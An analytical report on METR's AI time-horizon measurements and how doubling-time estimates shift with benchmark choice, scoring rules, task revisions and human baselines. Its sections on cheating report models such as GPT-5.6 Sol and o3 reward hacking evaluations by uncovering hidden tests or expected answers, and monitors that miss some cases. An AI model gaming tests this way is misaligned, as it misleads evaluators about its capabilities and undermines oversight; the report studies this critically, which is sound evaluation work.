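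Lyptus found slower growth than METR. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported a doubling time of 196 days (6.4 months) since 2019 and 2.9 months since 2024. Lyptus's doubling times are about 1.5 and 2 times as long, respectively (our calculation). Leaked solutions should make growth look faster, yet Lyptus's suite, which is built largely on public benchmarks, showed slower growth. This is only weak evidence against contamination because the two suites differ in so many ways. Both show faster growth since 2024.

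The closest comparison with METR comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a suite of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculated that the 80% horizon on METR's software tasks doubled every 4.2 months over a similar period and set of models.

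The estimated doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 in one quarter, which shows how much a fit over a short period can change. Removing any one model from the February fit gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model explains the drop. But the November estimate may have started from an earlier date, in which case part of the drop comes from the choice of period.

Removing models also can't reveal a fault in the tasks, because all the models are tested on the same ones. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human times for them. Experts' estimates might overstate the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest. If the measured horizon had doubled 3.6 times in 17 months, one of those doublings would then be spurious, and the true doubling time would be about 6.5 months (own calculation).

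AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task probably has the opposite effect, making growth look slower. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the limit restricts how long it can work on a problem. AISI finds that recent models benefit most from a larger budget, so a fixed limit holds them back more than it does older models. Without the limit, however, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

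Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than even the 4.7-month trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in every run, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them in every run. AISI doesn't know whether this is a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and results on six tasks that the models nearly always pass aren't enough to tell.

### Everyday work graded by the people who do it

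Hacking exercises and mathematics problems are easy to grade automatically. An MIT study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, instead used about 3,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs and collected 17,000 evaluations from workers who do them. According to Clark, the best models had a 50% success rate on tasks of three to four hours in the second quarter of 2024 and on one-week tasks in the third quarter of 2025.

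Assuming a 40-hour week, that is a doubling time of 4.0 to 4.5 months, which on its own would seem to support METR strongly. However, the length of task that models completed 70% of the time rose from one minute to one hour, which implies a doubling time of 2.5 months (own calculations). Such different rates from the same data suggest that the horizon doesn't measure something stable.

Success hardly depends on task length in this study. The two success rates in 2025 imply a β of about 0.23, and those in 2024 imply 0.16. METR's study of nine benchmarks excluded any benchmark where most models had a β below 0.25, so it would probably have excluded this one. At 0.23, raising the success rate from 50% to 55% makes the horizon 2.4 times as long (own calculations). The 2024 and 2025 success rates are good evidence that models are improving at realistic work, but very weak evidence about a doubling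 time.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading any time horizon alongside a plot of how task difficulty for AI changes with the time humans take, especially on new benchmarks. Such a plot would show this problem immediately.

### Do the other suites share METR's faults?

Witkin doesn't accept any of this as confirmation. When a reader at Transformer pointed to METR's nine-benchmark study, he replied that the other benchmarks have many of the same problems: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly questions whether benchmarks with the same trend are independent evidence.

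His complaint about guessed times is correct for most of the suites, including more than half of AISI's tasks. It applies less to GPQA Diamond, WebArena and OSWorld, which have times or recordings from people who did the tasks. A wrong guess can distort the doubling time. For LiveCodeBench, Kwa estimated that hard problems take five times as long as easy ones. If they took only 2.5 times as long, a measured doubling time of four months would become seven (own calculation).

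But guesses could produce the same false trend everywhere only if they all stretched the scale in the same direction. That seems unlikely, because they come from sources as different as an exam's time limit, one researcher's interview practice and security experts' judgment. The labels on SWE-bench did stretch the scale, and the resulting doubling time was conspicuously shorter than METR's.

Witkin's point about realism is harder to answer. Self-driving is the test least like an artificial benchmark, and it shows by far the slowest growth. But that comparison is flawed, because drivers may use Tesla's system only where they expect it to work, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead. The MIT tasks are also realistic and show rapid improvement, but their horizons are too unstable to give a reliable rate.

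Training on similar tasks is the most serious of the three problems because its effect could grow over time in every suite at once. A program can grade nearly all of these tasks, which makes it easy to train models on similar ones. Models can't have memorized the fresh problems on LiveCodeBench, but they could have practiced on thousands like them.

A commenter on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* predicted this kind of split, with horizons doubling every three to four months on well-defined tasks but keeping to the long-run rate of doubling every seven months on more realistic work. If that is right, the ratio between the two horizons would grow by a factor of about 3.3 each year (own calculation, using 3.5 months for the well-defined tasks).

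METR's messiness comparison found no such gap, but it ended in May 2025 and used tasks that were only slightly messy and mostly gradable by a program. A gap between benchmark tasks and realistic work could therefore have opened without showing up in the comparison.

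## How much depends on what counts as a success?

The rule for counting successes hardly affects the doubling time since 2019, but it can change the doubling time over the past year by a factor of almost three. METR's method scores every attempt as a success or a failure, usually with a program. METR still has to decide what to do when a model cheats, whether to count work that passes the program's check but that a person would reject, and what threshold to set for success.

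### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 and got three very different time horizons from the same attempts, depending on how it treated cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In some attempts, for example, Sol uncovered hidden tests or the expected answer. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had run on the same scaffold.

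| Cheating attempts | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval | Doubling time from o3 | Doubling time from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 166 days | 158 days |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 83 days | 117 days |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Under 61 days | Under 99 days |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR doesn't consider any of the three horizons robust, and the two longer ones are far beyond the 16 hours its suite can reliably measure.

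Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that Sol would have failed them all if it couldn't cheat, and counting them as successes assumes it would have passed them all. The horizon for honest work should therefore lie between 11.3 hours and the top figure, apart from sampling error and any cheating METR missed.

Dropping the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

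We calculated the last two columns of the table by drawing a line to Sol from either o3 (110 minutes, April 2025) or GPT-4 (3.5 minutes, March 2023), using the date of METR's report as Sol's date. From o3, growth looks slower than METR's 131-day trend if cheating counts as failure, and faster than its 89-day trend if cheating counts as success. The range is narrower from GPT-4 because the same difference in Sol's time horizon is spread over more than three years.

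Sampling error matters almost as much as the choice of scoring rule. If cheating counts as failure, the 5-to-40-hour interval for the time horizon is consistent with a doubling time since o3 of between 98 and 301 days (own calculation).

METR concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable argument for a figure near the low end. But because the argument relies partly on the long-term trend, Sol's result can't be independent evidence for that trend. At 11.3 hours, Sol may not affect the trend line anyway, because METR fits the line to leading models and Sol would trail earlier models.

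### Is cheating becoming more common?

Cheating has probably become more common, but METR hasn't published comparable rates for successive models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its HCAST runs and about 30% of its RE-Bench runs, including every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because models can see the whole scoring function, which makes it easier to bypass. If METR ran every task equally often, o3's rate across both sets was between 2% and 3% (own calculation).

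In November 2025, METR used a GPT-5-based monitor to check 385 HCAST and RE-Bench runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and reviewers confirmed cheating in 14 of them, or 3.6% of all the runs. That is slightly above o3's estimated rate, but METR used different detection methods for o3. The Codex-Max report gives GPT-5's time horizons but not its cheating rate, and METR gave no percentage for Sol.

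The rest of the evidence is less precise. METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models, although it hadn't measured their overall rates. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says the behavior became increasingly evident in early and mid 2025. But its source is METR's o3 report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

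The effect of cheating on the time horizon has grown much more clearly than its frequency.

| Model | Horizon if cheating fails | Horizon if cheating succeeds | Ratio (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2 h 45 min | 3 h 48 min | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4, April 2026 | 5.7 h | 13 h | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 11.3 h | Over 270 h | Over 24 |

The middle row is less reliable than the others because it comes from Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item. Even without that row, the ratio rises from 1.4 to at least 24 in seven months.

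Counting Codex-Max's 14 cheating runs as successes would have lengthened its horizon by 38%, or a little over 2% per run (own calculation). A false success can matter even more for a stronger model, whose horizon depends on a few long tasks.

Counting cheating as success would introduce a very large error that grows with newer models. The doubling time from Codex-Max to Sol would be at most 36 days, compared with 107 days if cheating counts as failure (own calculations, with Codex-Max measured on TH1 and Sol on TH1.1). Other scoring errors have little effect on the doubling time because they change models' horizons by similar proportions. For example, when METR removed seven tasks where Codex-Max's failures seemed unfair, the horizons of Codex-Max and GPT-5 both rose by about 28%.

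METR's usual rule keeps detected cheating from inflating the trend, but some cheating may go undetected. METR checks runs with language models and keyword searches, and several people review the flagged runs. The monitor it used for Codex-Max caught 95% of known examples of cheating from other models.

In an earlier, less reassuring check, METR searched a set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's RE-Bench runs both with a cruder monitor and by inspecting unusually high scores. Together, the two searches found five cases of cheating, but only two turned up in both. METR said its count for o3 might therefore be a significant underestimate.

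Undetected cheating could have inflated Sol's 11.3-hour horizon. If METR missed 5% of Sol's successful cheating runs, the horizon would be about 18% too long. If it missed 20%, the horizon would be more than twice as long as it should be. These rough calculations assume that every cheating run lengthens the horizon by the same proportion.

The usual rule of counting cheating as failure can also make horizons too short, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. If newer models cheat more, the rule shortens their horizons more, and the measured doubling time becomes too long. METR's data can't show whether this effect is larger or smaller than that of undetected cheating.

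METR had little success when it asked models not to cheat. It added instructions to one RE-Bench task and ran o3 20 times with each version. MIRI's overview gives cheating rates of 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the designer likely intended. With so few runs, the increase could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the instruction helped. METR still thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can influence cheating rates, which makes rates from different evaluations hard to compare.

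Making tasks harder to cheat on avoids some of these problems, and METR removed some tasks that were easy to cheat on when it created TH1.1. The 2019–2025 trend needs less correction. Kwa and colleagues noticed that models sometimes used forbidden methods that the scorer couldn't catch on one RE-Bench task, but said cheating didn't meaningfully affect their results.

### Would a maintainer accept the work?

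A model can pass every test without cheating and still produce code that nobody would use. To find out how often this happens, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified issues. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from five models, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

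The maintainers reviewed each patch as they normally would and decided whether to merge it into the project. METR didn't tell them who had written the patches. It also included 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%.

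Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under automatic grading. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked a small sample covering 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But OpenAI found many overly strict tests among the harder issues, so METR's assumption may be unfair to the strongest models.

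METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions | Ratio (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 4 min | 2 min | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min | 6 |

The ratio is larger for all the later models than for the first, as it would be if the tests' error were growing. A least-squares line through these rounded horizons gives a doubling time of about 130 days by the tests and 420 days by the maintainers' decisions (own calculations). The difference, about 290 days, is close to METR's estimate of 9.8 months.

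But this result is very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 years slower under maintainers' decisions to two months faster. GPT-5 also strongly affects the result, because maintainers found its code quality much worse than that of Anthropic's models. Without GPT-5, the two doubling times are 125 and 253 days (own calculations).

The maintainers' horizons are also less reliable because they are so short. METR warns that measuring them requires extrapolation because SWE-bench covers too narrow a range of task lengths. In METR's earlier conversion of the time labels, the shortest tasks counted as about four minutes long, so a two-minute horizon would be shorter than any task in the set.

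Acceptance rates avoid the problem with the time labels, but they are also inconclusive. Scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly under maintainers' decisions than under the tests (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, scores rose faster under maintainers' decisions.

If the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments widened as the table suggests, and METR's tasks had the same problem, a measured doubling time of 131 days would correspond to a true one of about 244 days (own calculation from the first and last models). No published study has compared the two for HCAST across several generations of models. The SWE-bench results are a good reason to run such a study, but they don't justify adopting 244 days as a correction.

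METR also doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the rejected patches. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the pass rate hardly rose, but the patches still improved, because many went from failing the tests to being rejected only for code quality.

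A yes-or-no decision about merging doesn't capture partial progress, so METR also tried a more lenient rule, under which a patch passed if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. Scores were still about half those from the tests, and they still rose about 10 points a year more slowly. Maintainers rejecting patches over small details therefore doesn't fully explain the gap.

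### Does the bar matter?

METR can also make success harder by requiring more reliability, but this barely changes the long-run trend. The doubling time is 204 days at 80% success and 207 days at 50%. Because these trends are so similar, METR expects a similar one at success rates above 80%, according to its web page of current estimates.

Both horizons come from the same success curve, and their ratio depends only on its steepness, β. If β has no trend over time, the horizons grow at the same rate. Comparing their growth therefore shows whether success curves are getting steeper or shallower, but not whether the successes are real, since a model may have cheated or produced work a maintainer would reject. If false successes inflated both horizons by the same growing factor, both doubling times would be wrong but would still agree.

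The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon has also grown since early 2025. On METR's first suite, GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five times as long as its 80% horizon of 26 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, released three months later, the ratio was almost eleven. Its 50% horizon was more than twice GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only one minute longer. Part of the increase may come from the curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 still had a ratio of about ten after the correction.

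AISI estimates that the 80% horizon on METR's tasks has been doubling every 4.2 months (about 128 days), which is also slower than METR's recent estimate of 89 days for the 50% horizon. The two estimates cover slightly different periods, but the 89-day figure may not apply to more reliable performance.

False successes on long tasks could produce this pattern, because they make the curve shallower and lengthen the 50% horizon more than the 80% one. But the same pattern would appear if models had really learned to complete long tasks some of the time without becoming much more reliable on shorter ones.

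The pass mark on each task also matters. The mark for RE-Bench may be too high, because the people whose scores set it could use AI tools. If so, strong models would lose more successes than weak ones, which rarely get near the mark, and the measured doubling time would be too long. Lucky guesses by early models can have a similar effect. Some SWAA questions are multiple choice, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly, which can lengthen the measured horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Kwa and colleagues say that this doesn't meaningfully change their results.

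They also tried continuous scoring, which has no pass mark. A model keeps its partial score on each task, and its horizon is the task length at which its average score is 0.5. For example, if people average 0.8 on a task and a model always scores 0.6, the model gets no successes under pass/fail scoring but 0.6 under continuous scoring. This method makes better use of the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks, where models often made progress without matching people. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of nearly two hours, about as long as o3's horizon under pass/fail scoring.

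Kwa and colleagues think continuous scoring overstates recent horizons, because averaging half marks on most tasks is easier than matching human performance half the time. It probably overstates growth too. Models are more likely to earn partial scores on longer tasks, so most of the extra credit goes to models strong enough to make progress on those tasks.

They also report that o3 remains above the long-run trend with continuous scoring, and take this as a sign that the possible speed-up in 2024 and early 2025 doesn't depend on the pass mark. But this adds little to the evidence from pass/fail scoring, because a method that tends to exaggerate recent growth would probably show a speed-up anyway.

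## How much depends on which tasks are used and how long people are said to take?

When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Leaving out the public tasks changes the estimate less. Errors in estimates of how long people take also have less effect on the trend, because most of them move all the horizons in the same direction. The main exception is random error in the lengths of long tasks, which makes growth look too fast because it inflates the newest models' horizons but hardly affects older ones.

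### From TH1 to TH1.1

To make TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks to TH1, all from HCAST, removed 15 and changed another 53. Of the changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new figure for how long people take, and 13 got both. That leaves 102 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 unchanged from TH1. METR then estimated new horizons for 14 of its 33 models, leaving out those that were no longer available, needed major changes to their scaffold, or had been far behind the leading models at release.

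| Models in the fit | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (95% interval 162 to 223) | 196 days, using TH1 values before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Since 2023, the doubling time on the new suite, TH1.1, is about 20% shorter than on TH1, which makes the growth rate 26% higher. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but that figure is the change in doubling time. The doubling times imply that horizons grow 6.9-fold a year on TH1.1 and 4.6-fold on TH1.

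The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR reused the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which fix the early end of the trend line. From GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled every 189 days using the TH1 value for Opus 4.5, and every 187 days using the TH1.1 value (own calculation). Retesting the three old models might not have made much difference, since their horizons come almost entirely from SWAA and all the new tasks are from HCAST. For the same reason, the long-run doubling time is a poor test of whether the choice of longer tasks matters.

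### Why the recent trend got steeper

The new suite lowered the horizons of the older models and raised those of the newer ones.

| Model | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.2 min | 5 min | −46% (arithmetic) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
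| o3 (April 2025) | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

A least-squares line through the eight models in the table gives a doubling time of 166 days on TH1 and 131 days on TH1.1, almost exactly the figures from METR's two fits since 2023. Those fits didn't use exactly the same models, but that isn't the reason for the change.

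The older models account for most of the difference. Changing only the first three horizons to their TH1.1 values shortens the doubling time from 166 days to 139, while changing only the other five shortens it to 155. In the fit since 2024, GPT-4o alone accounts for most of the difference. A line through the last six models in the table gives a doubling time of 114 days on TH1 and 91 on TH1.1, and changing only GPT-4o's horizon shortens the TH1 figure to 96 (own calculations).

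This is weak evidence for a faster trend. On both suites, all three GPT-4 models have horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that task length hardly affects difficulty for AI. They think a jump from 4 to 15 minutes may be quite a small improvement, so the large percentage falls may reflect only slightly worse results.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones, since it updated the suite without rigid selection criteria. This could lower the older models' horizons. According to METR's January note on limitations, benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. GPT-4o is likely to fail a task written this way in 2024. Adding many such tasks would lower GPT-4o's horizon more than GPT-5's and make the measured doubling time too short.

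It's also possible that 131 days is instead the better figure. METR removed or changed tasks that had scoring errors or that models could easily pass by an unintended route. If the GPT-4 models had been getting undeserved credit on those tasks, their old horizons were too long. METR doesn't say how much each kind of revision contributed, so we can't tell from its data which explanation is right.

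TH1.1 is clearly better for the newest models. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and the upper end of the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR considers the new suite an improvement overall, despite the slight change in what it measures.

The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This offers limited reassurance because, as METR points out, the interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap heavily. Replacing or revising only part of the suite moved the estimate almost to the interval's lower end.

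In both TH1 and the revised suite, starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time by about a third. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post, cites the revision as confirmation that progress has sped up since 2024, a claim that had previously relied on six data points. But the revision retested many of the same models on many of the same tasks, so it was likely to reproduce the shorter doubling time whether the cause was real acceleration or a flaw that both suites share.

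### Did the new software matter?

METR also changed the software it uses to run its tests, replacing its own system, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. To separate the effect of this change from the effect of changing the tasks, it ran some models on the same tasks in both systems.

| Model | TH1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1 tasks, Inspect | TH1.1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1.1 tasks, Inspect |
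|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | not run | 320 min |

METR concluded that the evaluation software explains a relatively small share of the changes in time horizons. The two evaluation platforms gave nearly the same results on the new tasks, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria on the old ones, perhaps because its scaffold happened to suit them.

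METR's conclusion holds for most models, but GPT-4o is harder to dismiss because it strongly influences the recent trend. Either the new tasks or the new software alone would have cut its horizon from about nine minutes to six. On the old tasks, a line through all five models gives a doubling time of 122 days in Vivaria and 105 in Inspect, and GPT-4o accounts for most of the difference. On the new tasks, the three models run in both systems give 82 and 76 days respectively, a difference that rounding GPT-4o's horizon to the nearest minute could entirely explain (own calculations).

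### The suite after TH1.1

METR soon described TH1.1 as "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) and said that stronger models would need longer tasks. The evaluations Kinniment and colleagues published in November add longer tasks and some that require judgment.

In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. Including many tasks like these in a time-horizon suite would shorten the horizons of today's models. The effect on the doubling time is harder to predict, because tasks that every model fails show no progress until a model starts to succeed.

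Newsroom America's summary doesn't give doubling times for the same models with and without the new tasks, so readers can't make the kind of comparison that METR made in January. It describes the human times for the longest added tasks as estimates, which continues a trend in METR's suites toward fewer human baselines for long tasks. Six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more had a human baseline in TH1, compared with only five of 31 in TH1.1.

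Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the TH1.1 tasks use an expert's estimate of the task's length because METR had no valid baseline. That is about 66 tasks, 26 of them eight hours or longer. About 84% of tasks in that longer group therefore have estimated lengths, compared with about 20% of the shorter ones (own calculation). The newest models' horizons depend mainly on the long tasks.

### Who the baseliners were and how METR paid them

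The human task times that METR has measured come from a small group. Witkin notes that 140 engineers made 563 attempts at the HCAST tasks, or about four each. Most came through the professional networks of METR's staff, and they typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. He argues that we can't learn how long "humans" take from about three successful attempts per task by people from one social circle.

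He is right about the word "humans". A different group of engineers might have taken twice as long. But that would affect the doubling time only if they were slower by a different factor on short tasks than on long ones.

Witkin's more unusual objection is that METR paid people by the hour. The HCAST baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who completed a task got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time people spent on it, and the fastest person got another bonus of their full hourly rate times that average. Most people had little chance of being the fastest, so Witkin thinks they had a financial incentive to work slowly.

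Someone on $100 an hour, doing a task that takes people four hours on average, would earn $600 for finishing in four hours, $800 for finishing in six, and $900 for finishing in three if nobody else was faster. Someone with no hope of winning the speed bonus would therefore earn more by taking six hours instead of four, but their pay per hour would drop from $150 to $133 (own calculations). Working slowly would pay off only if they had no other work at a similar rate.

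The payment scheme may still have made people take longer on some tasks, but nobody has measured how much longer, or whether the effect was greater on long tasks than on short ones. A reader of Witkin's article suggested a sensible test, which is to predict how quickly people would work under different incentives and have METR or another group repeat the timings.

METR didn't comment on the article before publication, but its January note answers some of the same criticisms. In the note, METR accepts that top engineers would be faster than its baseliners and that different conventions could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. For example, averaging times with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would increase task lengths by about 25%. METR considers consistency most important, and using the same convention throughout does protect the doubling time, as long as the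 convention changes the lengths of short and long tasks by the same proportion.

### Failed attempts and missing context

METR leaves out failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes people. If one person finishes a task in two hours and another gives up after six, METR records a two-hour task. Survival analysis, a method for data in which some people never reach the end, would also use the second attempt as evidence that the task can take more than six hours.

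METR left out people's failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. METR agrees in its note that including these attempts would make the estimated task times longer. ErnestScribbler found that including them raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. Even if the increase were 28% for the oldest model in a three-year fit and 47% for the newest, a measured doubling time of 131 days would fall only to 128 (own calculation). Leaving them out therefore makes METR's horizons too short and, if anything, its doubling time slightly too long.

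ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether harder tasks went to stronger people. If they did, this would bias the result in the same direction, because those tasks would seem shorter than they are for an average baseliner. That would compress the long end of the scale and understate the models' growth.

People's lack of context makes tasks look longer, especially short ones. METR watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding.

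Witkin rightly cites this as strong evidence that METR's human times are inflated. But a fixed delay also makes growth look too slow. If reading the instructions took five minutes on every task, removing that time would halve a ten-minute task but shorten an eight-hour task by only 1%. The gap between the two would grow from 5.6 doublings to 6.6, so a measured doubling time of 131 days across that range would fall to about 111 days (own calculation). The correction would probably be smaller in practice, because instructions for an eight-hour task likely take longer to read than those for a ten-minute task.

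Several of the known biases in the human times therefore lead METR to understate growth, even where they make its time horizons too long. Witkin's argument that growth is overstated requires a bias that inflates human times more for long tasks than for short ones. He suggests that a lack of specialist expertise does this, but METR's few comparisons between maintainers and contractors don't show that pattern. Random error is a better argument for his conclusion.

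### Why random errors don't cancel out

In March, METR measured how much the human times vary. It assumed that each successful attempt takes the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and estimated the typical size of that factor from tasks with several attempts. About 80% of individual times fall within a factor of three of the true length. METR also tested its researchers' estimates of task length, using tasks that they had estimated before people were timed. About 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four.

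Averaging several people's completion times reduces the error. With three successful attempts, the average should be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time (own calculation from METR's noise model). But most of the long tasks have only an estimated length.

Errors this large produce a bias at the long end of a task suite, even if they are equally likely to be too high or too low. For example, a suite might have 20 four-hour tasks, ten eight-hour tasks, five sixteen-hour tasks and nothing longer. Suppose a researcher estimates double the true length for one in five tasks of each length, and half the true length for another one in five. Five tasks end up labeled as sixteen hours long, of which three are sixteen-hour tasks and two are overestimated eight-hour tasks. No underestimated 32-hour tasks balance those two, because the suite doesn't have any. The true average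 length of the five is about 12 hours (own example, using the geometric mean).

When the longest tasks in a suite mostly have overestimated times, a model that can do many 12-hour tasks seems able to do 16-hour ones, so its estimated 50% horizon is too long. Models with horizons in the middle of the suite are less affected, because the tasks around their horizons include both overestimates and underestimates. The bias grows as models improve and their horizons get closer to the length of the longest tasks.

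Noise has the opposite effect on 80% horizons. If a four-hour task is labeled as 30 minutes, a strong model may fail what looks like an easy task. A few failures like that lower the curve at short lengths, where the 80% horizon lies. METR suggests correcting for noise might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though it can't rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

### Capping the long tasks

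METR tried two ways to estimate how much noise inflates the 50% horizons. The simpler one counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours long. METR had good reason to think several tasks do take at least that long, so this cap should remove exaggerated lengths without assuming that no long tasks exist.

The cap shortened recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15% and had less effect on older models. A reduction of that size in Claude Opus 4.6's horizon would lengthen the doubling time since GPT-4 from 138 days to 141 or 142 (own calculation).

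Some horizons stayed above eight hours even with the cap, which METR takes as a sign that wildly exaggerated task lengths weren't responsible for them. But the cap can't correct other errors, such as a two-hour task labeled as six hours.

### Adding noise in order to remove it

METR's second method, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), adds more noise to the task lengths. The idea is that if this lengthens a horizon, the noise already in the data has probably lengthened it too.

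METR multiplied the HCAST and RE-Bench task lengths by random factors, larger for estimated times than for those averaged from several people. It left the SWAA times alone. For each level of added noise, it made 200 altered datasets and fitted the success curves again. It then modeled the average change as

horizon with added noise / observed horizon = exp(bλ)

where λ is the amount of noise added and b measures how sensitive the horizon is to it. At λ = 1, METR has added as much noise as it thinks the original data contain. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate of what the horizon would be with no noise.

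For Opus 4.6, this correction cut the 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 36%. That implies b is about 0.45, so adding noise a second time lengthened the horizon by about 57% on average (own calculation). On private tasks alone, the correction lowered the estimate from 7 hours 11 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

METR warns against relying on these exact numbers. No dataset has less noise than the original, so SIMEX has to extend a curve into a region with no data. The results also varied between simulations. Adding about as much noise as METR thinks the data already contains left the horizon unchanged in some and made it 2.5 times as long in others. The right correction for the best models could therefore be anything from zero to a 60% reduction.

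The adjustments make the recent trend slower, but it remains fast.

| Horizon used for Opus 4.6 | Doubling time from GPT-4 | Doubling time from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Published, 11 h 59 min | 138 days | 88 days |
| SIMEX on all tasks, 7 h 38 min | 151 days | 97 days |
| SIMEX on private tasks, 5 h 20 min | 163 days | 106 days |

This report's calculations use two models for each doubling time in the table. They leave the older horizons unchanged because METR found that noise had no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. Fitting a line through 12 evenly spaced models instead gives a doubling time of 138 days. Cutting the last model's horizon by 36% raises that to 143 days, and cutting the last three by 36% raises it to 151.

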